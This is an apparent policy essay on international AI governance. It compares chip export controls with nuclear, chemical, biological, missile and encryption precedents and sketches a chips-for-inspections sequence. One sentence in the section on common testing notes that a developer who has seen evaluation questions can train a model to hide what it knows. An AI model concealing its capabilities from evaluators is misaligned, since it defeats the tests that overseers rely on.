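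A further update followed on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). It added equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it also added more computing chips.

A veto can therefore delay export controls without preventing them, but the delay can be significant. More than three years passed between the invasion of Ukraine and the first EU-wide controls on the blocked items. The workaround also depends on Wassenaar, because officials had already discussed the technical definitions there. SIPRI notes that proposals for a replacement regime have gained little support, and that the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

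Countries with a common control list can still have different export policies. The EU requires a licence to export listed items to any destination and lets national officials decide whom to refuse, whereas American chip controls are aimed mainly at China. SIPRI warns that controls against particular states weaken the legitimacy of regimes whose lists apply to everyone. A supplier group formed to slow China would be closer to CoCom, but CoCom's members traded little with the Soviet bloc, while today's suppliers sell heavily to China.

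### How treaties and supplier groups developed together

For nuclear and chemical weapons, governments created both treaties and export controls, and each made up for weaknesses in the other.

| Weapons | Treaty | Main negotiations | Supplier group | Treaty inspectors | Serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | 1965–1968 | Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Yes, from the IAEA | Iraq's secret programme, exposed in 1991 |
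| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | 1980–1992 | Australia Group, 1985 | Yes | Syria's sarin attacks in 2017 |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | 1969–1971 | Australia Group, since the early 1990s | None | Soviet programme, admitted in 1992 |
| Missiles | None | – | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | None | No treaty to violate |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless inspections apply. In 1974 India, which was outside the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Within about a year the main exporters were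 meeting as an informal group to agree on common conditions of sale. The group included France, an important supplier that did not join the treaty until 1992.

Iraq then evaded both. It was a party to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings at a site the IAEA had been visiting. Iraq had bought much of the equipment from Western companies, because many dual-use items, such as precision machine tools, were outside every regime's controls.

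Governments fixed weaknesses in both export controls and inspections. Nuclear suppliers agreed on a list of dual-use goods to control in 1992, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access beyond declared sites. Inspectors also began to use export data as evidence, since a country that buys centrifuge parts but has declared no enrichment plant needs to explain the purchase.

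For chemical weapons, the supplier group came before the treaty. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using poison gas against Iran. Iraq had obtained some of the ingredients through ordinary trade, and in 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to compare their controls. Negotiators in Geneva took another seven years to finish the treaty, which entered into force almost five years later. In June 2026 the group had 42 member countries plus the European Union, and all of them keep sovereign control over licensing, according to Australia Group (2026).

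The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to declare and destroy their stockpiles, including the huge American and Russian ones. Exporters could not have achieved this on their own. Inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last declared weapons had been destroyed. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful rule for suspected cheating. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block such an inspection. However, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so nobody knows how a great power would respond to one.

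Syria shows the limits of enforcement. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the treaty's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights four years after the attack.

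In both fields, supplier groups formed quickly after a shock, while the treaties took between three and twelve years to negotiate. This supports the view that export controls are the faster route. It does not support using them in place of a treaty, because exporters could not have inspected Iraq's laboratories or destroyed the superpowers' chemical weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors and suppliers without a treaty

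The Biological Weapons Convention took only about two years to negotiate, largely because it left out inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon began expanding its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other governments no right to inspect the laboratory.

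The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each had independently had a 1% chance of reporting it each year, as in the earlier calculation about whistleblowers, the secret would almost certainly have come out within months. But the first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. A state that controls travel, housing and the police can keep a very large project secret, which is discouraging for any AI treaty that relies on insiders to report violations.

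From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and military secrets at risk. American companies and officials would make the same argument against inspections of AI laboratories. Export controls on pathogens and equipment continued, but they would have done little about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had its own scientists and factories.

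Missiles, by contrast, are covered by a supplier group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987 with seven Western countries and now has 35 members. By default, members refuse to export any missile that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, or its main components. These controls, along with American pressure, helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi support. But no treaty forbids countries to build such missiles, or forbids countries outside the group to sell them.

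A supplier regime restrains only the suppliers that have joined it, and North Korea had not joined the one for missiles. In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded a cargo ship in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles, bound for Yemen, under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship continue because it could find no legal authority to seize the cargo.

National discretion can also loosen a regime. In 2020, after failing to persuade the other members to change the missile guidelines, the United States decided to treat many large drones as less sensitive than the guidelines implied. An agreement to restrict AI chips could be loosened in the same way if it left every decision to national governments, as Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200 chips suggest.

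### Two attempts to control software

Earlier treaties and supplier groups mostly cover physical objects. Governments have twice seriously tried to control the spread of widely useful software, and both times they had to back down.

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. It generally let companies export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which gives

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

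possible keys. A French student with access to about 120 workstations broke one such key in eight days in 1995. In 1997 a student in California needed three and a half hours. Netscape's browser for American users had 128-bit keys, with 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possibilities. The limit was meant to keep foreign messages readable to American intelligence, but as computers improved, it left foreign customers with products that students could break.

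The controls also failed to keep the strong versions from spreading abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the source code in books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That year a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case.

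In January 2000 the government gave up most of the policy. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. The old limits did damage long afterwards because developers had never removed support for the weak "export-grade" keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites to use them.

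Wassenaar's members made the second attempt in 2013, when they added controls related to "intrusion software", programs that get around a computer's defences to extract data or change how it runs. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They excluded the software itself so that victims would not become exporters by carrying an infected laptop abroad.

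Security researchers use much the same technology to find flaws and warn the companies affected. In May 2015 BIS proposed rules to apply the entry, and Google and many others objected that an engineer might need a licence to report a bug to a colleague in another country. BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and clarified that the entry did not cover ordinary software updates. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

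The amended control has been of some use. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. But a licence requirement only helps if the licensing government wants to refuse the sale. The best-known spyware, Pegasus, came from Israel, which follows Wassenaar's lists but is not a member, and Israel's defence ministry approved the sales.

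Published model weights are as hard to restrict as PGP was, because one copy abroad is enough to defeat the control. Closed weights are easier to restrict, because reproducing a frontier model takes thousands of chips as well as the method, whereas a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description. The intrusion-software case shows the risk of defining a control too broadly. A control on "models capable of finding software flaws" would also cover the models that defenders use to fix those flaws, unless it had exemptions from the start.

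Encryption controls also offer a precedent for drafting AI controls. The EU's dual-use list has a general exemption for software sold at retail. That exemption still does not cover encryption products, although anything in the public domain is exempt. Legislators could withdraw the retail exemption from powerful AI models in the same way.

### How often treaties achieve their aims

Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties. To find a general pattern, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for studies that measured treaties' effects. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* covers the 224 studies they found and includes a meta-analysis of the 82 of higher quality.

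Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that could potentially make these other treaties more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations rather than through slower legal processes.

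This weakens the case for an AI treaty that consists of promises and annual reports more than the case for one with inspections and penalties. The finding on enforcement is also hard to interpret, because governments may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. Downs and colleagues made a similar point about high compliance rates.

An average across treaties on many subjects may also hide successes in arms control. Only a handful of arms treaties exist, and researchers can't observe what states would have done without them. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, even though many states joined because they had no interest in acquiring them.

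The study also does not show that export controls work better, because Hoffman and colleagues did not compare treaties with supplier regimes. Those regimes have no collective enforcement, so the objection that a treaty would lack penalties also applies to Wassenaar.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries

People who hope for an AI treaty usually point to nuclear history. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The most useful similarity to AI is that both technologies have a physical bottleneck. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs many advanced chips. In both cases a few suppliers control the hardest steps of production.

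But physics fixes the amount of material a bomb needs, at least roughly. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the quantity from which a state could make one, and the figure has served for decades. Suppose it fell as fast as Scher and colleagues assume that the compute for a given AI ability falls, by a factor of three a year. After three years it would be

25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 0.9 kg.

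Inspectors would have to find much smaller thefts every year, and every old stockpile would become more dangerous in storage, problems that no nuclear agreement has had to deal with.

Civilian and military uranium also differ clearly in enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cotton cloth and analyse months later. Training a dangerous AI model leaves no such residue, and the data center looks the same as one that has trained a harmless model. A thief can also make a thousand copies of stolen model weights, which is impossible with plutonium.

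Inspectors enforcing a low compute limit would also have less time to detect a violation than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapons-usable material within about a month, because a state would need weeks to turn it into a bomb. By the earlier estimate, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would exceed MIRI's limit in three days but need nearly ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The nuclear timetable is therefore a reasonable guide only for a high compute limit.

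AI also differs from nuclear weapons politically. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members had no nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them, while five states were allowed to keep theirs. A chip agreement modelled on it could limit the spread of advanced AI, but a treaty against dangerous development has to restrain those already ahead. The precedents for that are the American and Soviet missile treaties, but those two governments were negotiating over weapons they owned, whereas most frontier AI systems belong to private companies that expect to sell them.

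The destructive power of nuclear weapons was also clear before anyone drafted a treaty. Governments in the 1960s agreed that the bomb worked, though they disagreed about who should have it. AI has caused no comparable disaster, but fear of losing control of it could give leaders a motive for restraint that was mostly absent from nuclear diplomacy.

The chemical treaty is the better guide to inspecting private companies. It applies to about 5,000 industrial sites, most of which make ordinary products, and before the pandemic its inspectors visited around 240 of them a year. At that rate they would need about two decades to see each site once, so they choose sites partly by risk and partly at random. Companies may cover equipment or papers that would reveal trade secrets if they show in another way that they are complying. American chemical manufacturers helped test these procedures during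 the negotiations and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, partly because they would have lost customers under its trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out.

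## Whether export controls help or hinder an agreement

Restrictions on AI chips could give countries a reason to join an AI agreement, much as the chemical treaty's trade restrictions won over American manufacturers. But the same restrictions could persuade China that any agreement is meant to hold it back. The effect depends largely on whether a country can get the restrictions lifted and what it has to do in return.

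China cannot currently get more chips by making its AI safer, because the American licensing policy of January 2026 sets no standard for how a Chinese buyer trains or tests its models.

### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would add such a standard. It would work alongside the International AI Agency described earlier, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA inspections.

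The agreement could start with only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. For many steps in making AI chips, there are only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Members would regulate their own frontier AI to the agency's standards and track their chips. They would also refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield adds that members could not use their own chips for excessively risky training runs, which ordinary export controls do not prevent.

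Compliant countries could buy unlimited chips, while non-compliant countries could still buy small quantities and reapply after changing their rules. The agreement would exclude ordinary electronics, since the chips it covers make up under 1% of high-end chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. **A register.** Each chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin.
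2. **A chain of custody.** The last recorded holder answers for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. **Security features in the chips.** These could include location checks, limits on linking chips together, and a component that stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission. One version would let several governments each veto a large training run.
4. **The condition.** Suppliers withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

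The first three phases would improve export controls even if governments never reached the fourth, so governments can begin without deciding whether they want the agency.

The penalty in the fourth phase works because chips age. Suppose two countries start level and one of them then gets no more chips. On the earlier assumptions, the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and training efficiency improves threefold. The supplied country's effective compute grows 12 times in a year, while the other country's grows only three times. Since

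12^0.44 ≈ 3,

the second country ends the year where the first was after 0.44 years. It is about seven months behind, and after two years it would be about 13 months behind. For a country with no chip industry, that is a serious loss. It would be a smaller one for China, which makes some of its own.

Some of Belfield's premises look weaker now than they did in September 2024. Belfield expected chip controls to continue because both American parties supported them, but the Trump administration has since licensed the H20 and H200 for export to China. Belfield also called smuggling relatively small, but the later median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

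Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies, without China. The agreement would then mainly stop a third country from becoming a "compute haven", where companies could train models that no regulator had checked. China could get its restrictions loosened by accepting verification, which Belfield considers better than a plain ban. But China would be applying to an agency its rivals had founded, under standards it had not helped write. Belfield expects the Gulf states to resent the arrangement too, for the same reasons India resents the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

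### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed making trade depend on safety standards. An international organisation would certify countries that met the standards, and each government would regulate its own companies. Certified countries would not sell chips or other AI inputs to uncertified countries, or import goods that those countries had made using AI.

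Aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency sets safety standards for national aviation regulators, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fall short. In January 2014 American officials downgraded India's safety rating, which barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

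| | Secure Chips Agreement | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for failing | No bulk purchases of the best chips | No AI inputs, and lost export markets |
| Whose help it needs | Five chip suppliers | The large importing economies too |
| Effect on a country that makes its own chips | Weak | Strong, if it depends on exports |
| Main practical problem | Smuggling | Tracing the use of AI in goods |

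Threatening to restrict China's access to export markets would still work after it had learned to make good chips, but the threat would be very hard to enforce. Customs officers can't tell whether an unapproved model helped to design a washing machine. A ban on AI services would be simpler and would target the danger more directly.

The United States is the hardest case for certification. It has no general licensing law for frontier models, so an honest assessor might refuse to certify it. European governments would then have to stop buying American AI, even though they have just promised to buy $40 billion of American chips. India accepted its downgrade because it needed the American market more than the United States needed Indian airlines. Few countries could put that kind of pressure on the United States. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI, so a certified country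 could still build any AI it wanted for its military.

### What chips could buy

People who see chip controls as leverage argue that China needs chips that only a few foreign companies make, so the United States can offer access in return for inspections. They are right about the suppliers, provided US allies sell and refuse on the same terms. It is less clear that China wants the chips enough to accept inspections, or that it would trust the offer.

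Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China orders few H200s because it wants to build its own chips, and that Chinese chip technology might still be years behind, according to *貝森特重申H200為芯片出口上限* (星島日報 [Sing Tao Daily], 2026). His remark is evidence against the offer, because China will not open its data centers to get H200s if it really has little use for them.

The small deliveries so far are consistent with his remark. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell far more chips, but those applications show what the companies hoped to sell, which may be much more than the buyers would have ordered.

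Even so, low orders are poor evidence of low demand. Chinese companies have smuggled Nvidia chips and rented them abroad, so they clearly want them. Their government has limited their purchases, and it can ease those limits. In September, Sing Tao Daily reported that China planned to let leading companies buy new Nvidia chips. An inspection agreement would be with the government, so its priorities would matter more than those of Alibaba or Tencent. The government seems to value independence from American suppliers more than a faster supply of older chips.

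Nobody has tested what China would concede in exchange for chips better than the H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, and China might respond differently to an offer of those.

China would also have to believe that the United States would deliver the chips and keep delivering them. The American record on this is poor. On 13 November Bessent said that China should get nothing better than the H100, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Nvidia H200 China Sales Policy Stays* (2026). A week later he described the H200 limit as settled. By then Nvidia had taken Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast. The AI Overwatch Act would make a refusal to sell Blackwell chips more credible, but it would also prevent a president from offering them in a negotiation while its ban lasted.

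The United States has traded away export restrictions before. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within five weeks, each government had suspended its measure for a year. The United States has also exchanged chip licences for a share of Nvidia's revenue and linked them to supplies of magnets. Access to technology can therefore win concessions, but the United States has used it to gain trade concessions and money, and has never publicly asked for anything on AI safety in return.

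### How controls could get in the way

The opposing argument is that the controls make an agreement less likely the longer they last, because Chinese leaders see them as a sign that the United States wants to contain their country. The argument also holds that the controls invite retaliation and speed up the growth of China's own supply, which will eventually make the controls useless.

American officials say openly that they want a lasting lead in AI, so Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that a proposed limit on training is meant to preserve that lead. They could suspect inspections as well, because a register of Chinese data centers would show American officials which companies were using smuggled chips and where new sanctions would do the most damage. China would probably want an amnesty for chips already in the country before it declared anything. An American president would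 find it hard to grant one while prosecutors were charging the smugglers.

The 2025 dispute over rare earths shows that China retaliates. But retaliating in trade is different from refusing to talk about AI. A small test of whether one leads to the other came in November 2026, when the United States announced its curbs on renting chips to Chinese companies and on sales to five more countries, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. In *Nvidia*, an opinion piece for National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the rule but asked whether Beijing would respond, perhaps with rare earths again.

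The meeting went ahead. Ng reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and AI safety was among the subjects they discussed. New controls don't automatically end talks. But this was an easy test, because neither leader was asking the other for inspections or limits. China may also be waiting until the trade truce expires in January. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the controls among the things that could still strain relations.

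American export controls have encouraged China's own chip industry, but the effect is easy to exaggerate. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have pursued its own industry anyway. The controls on chips did send customers to Huawei, but the controls on chipmaking machines limit how much it can supply.

Exporting countries could keep some leverage by selling China chips with conditions attached while withholding the machines used to make them. China would have to return for each new generation of chips, but if it had the machines it might never need to. If China anticipates this, however, it will keep discouraging chip purchases, roughly as it has done so far.

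There is only weak evidence that export controls are bringing an agreement closer, but the evidence does not show that they rule one out. Controls can work as leverage only if they come with a demand that China could meet. Otherwise, they slow China down but give it no reason to negotiate.

### Agreements that need no chips

Governments could start with agreements that don't involve the chip dispute. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before they turn to AI and chips. Some AI agreements would also be fairly easy.

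Incident notification has a good precedent. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which was in force by the end of October. States that join agree to report releases that could affect other countries, but they don't have to give up any reactors.

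An AI version would need a definition of a serious incident, a deadline and a named office in each country. It would also need national laws that oblige companies to report incidents, because a government cannot use a hotline to warn another about an accident that its own company has not reported to it. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for four weeks before it told Australia.

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could be a single sentence, like the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024. Bessent says the wider promise he describes has nothing to do with competition, according to 星島日報. That explains why it is easy to accept, since a government that keeps the decision in human hands gives up nothing it wanted. But nobody could verify the promise by inspecting a rival's nuclear command system, so it would rest on shared interest. It would also leave open how far officers may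 rely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles, and such reliance may be the more likely cause of a mistaken launch.

Common testing would do more to prepare for a larger agreement. American and Chinese institutes could each use the same method to test whether their own country's models can break into a protected network, then compare results without exchanging model weights. The most useful tests would be hard to share, because a good test of help with biological weapons contains dangerous information, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to hide what it knows. The institutes could begin with cyber tests on invented networks and agree in advance which results would count as dangerous, so that they have a common view of the risk.

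### A framework convention and the talks on autonomous weapons

States can join a framework convention without accepting every protocol that later adds specific rules to it. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues to use this form for AI. Under the proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

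The obvious model is the ozone convention of 1985, which led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. A less encouraging one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which has five protocols on particular weapons, the most recent adopted in 2003. States have used this convention to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years, but they have not adopted a protocol on them.

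In late October 2026, talks on an AI weapons treaty seemed close to a breakthrough. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on an "instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but China did not.

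The convention's review conference, which decides by consensus, opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Friday afternoon, supporters of a treaty had retreated from a "protocol" to a "framework protocol", and during the night they retreated again to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, in the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions had been removed.

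The convention's 128 parties therefore agreed that a group of experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether the text should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was still no mandate to negotiate binding rules.

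Fewer states supported a treaty than the 163 to 5 vote suggests, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. JURIST reports that campaigners counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to one. Those states could still negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would get clear rules quickly, but probably without the United States or Russia.

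For an AI convention, the voting rule would matter as much as the subject. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds every party. Under the weapons convention, a single party can block a new rule. The United States and China would not let a majority set limits on their AI companies. They might accept majority votes on smaller matters, such as the format of incident reports or the method for a common test, which would prevent one country from blocking those decisions.

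### Whether small steps take the place of large ones

Critics of small agreements fear that governments will sign them, claim success and stop. The ban on nuclear tests is a good example. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and once the tests moved underground, much of the pressure for a complete ban disappeared. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force.

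The autonomous-weapons talks may end the same way. According to Løvold, the campaign Stop Killer Robots said before the conference that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". States accepted such a mandate anyway, and for two years any government that opposes a treaty can say that talks are under way.

A small agreement can displace a larger one only if governments might otherwise have reached the larger one. Neither Washington nor Beijing is offering to limit training, so an incident channel currently does very little to reduce the chance of a cap. The danger would come after a serious accident, when public alarm might make stricter rules possible and governments could cite the channel as proof that they had already acted.

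Negotiators can reduce that risk through the wording of the agreement. An incident agreement could require the parties to meet within 30 days of any accident above a stated severity and publish what they decided. It could also expire after three years unless they renewed it, so they would have to revisit the subject. Neither clause would force a government to accept further commitments, but a government that refused would have to do so publicly. A small agreement is also more likely to lead to a larger one if it produces something the larger one needs, such as common tests or a chip register. A promise about nuclear launch is valuable but would not provide this.

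### One possible sequence

The steps below would combine export controls with agreements. Each depends on conditions that do not all exist yet.

| Step | What must be true first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written incident procedure | Companies must report serious incidents to their governments | Channel agreed, no published procedure |
| 2. Common tests | Both governments can require tests before release | Talks planned, American bills pending |
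| 3. Suppliers' chip register | Five suppliers share records, and outsiders can examine the tracking devices | Chip-tracking bill not yet law |
| 4. Chips for inspections | China values the chips, and both countries admit inspectors | No such offer from either side |
| 5. Framework convention | Wide membership and, for the United States, 67 senators | No negotiations |
| 6. Limit on training | Both governments believe the danger, and inspectors can find hidden sites | Trump opposes global rules |

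Steps 1 to 3 could run at the same time, since the suppliers can build a register while the two governments discuss accidents and tests. Export controls would either help or fail at step 4. The United States would release chips in batches, and China would declare its large data centers, give notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP and let inspectors in every 90 days. The United States would have to accept the same inspections at home.

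The batches should be small enough that a diverted one could not complete such a run before the next visit. An H200 performs 989 × 10^12 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, over the 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, the limit is about 32,500 chips:

32,500 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

That comes to 130,000 chips a year, or 15% of the number the Commerce Department approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026 without asking for inspections. Inspectors would also have to keep checking the earlier batches, because a full year's deliveries used together could complete the same run in about three weeks. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States could stop the next batch but not recover the chips already delivered.

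A safe batch may be too small to tempt China. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million advanced chips to China, so the exchange would increase its stock by only about 12% a year. Larger batches, or Blackwell chips, would be more attractive to China but would increase the loss to the United States if China cheated. More frequent inspections would allow larger batches, but China would have to concede more. The two sides could agree only if some combination of batch size, chip type and inspection frequency gave China enough to justify the inspections and kept the potential loss from cheating tolerable for the United States.

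Each year of growth in Chinese chip production makes the same batch of chips worth less to Beijing, so an American government that wanted to use its controls this way would do better to make the offer before step 2 is complete. If China refused, the United States could keep its controls, and the incident procedure and common tests would still be useful. A framework convention could also follow without the exchange, but the limit in step 6 would require it, because neither government would trust a cap on training in the other's data centers if it had never been allowed to enter them.
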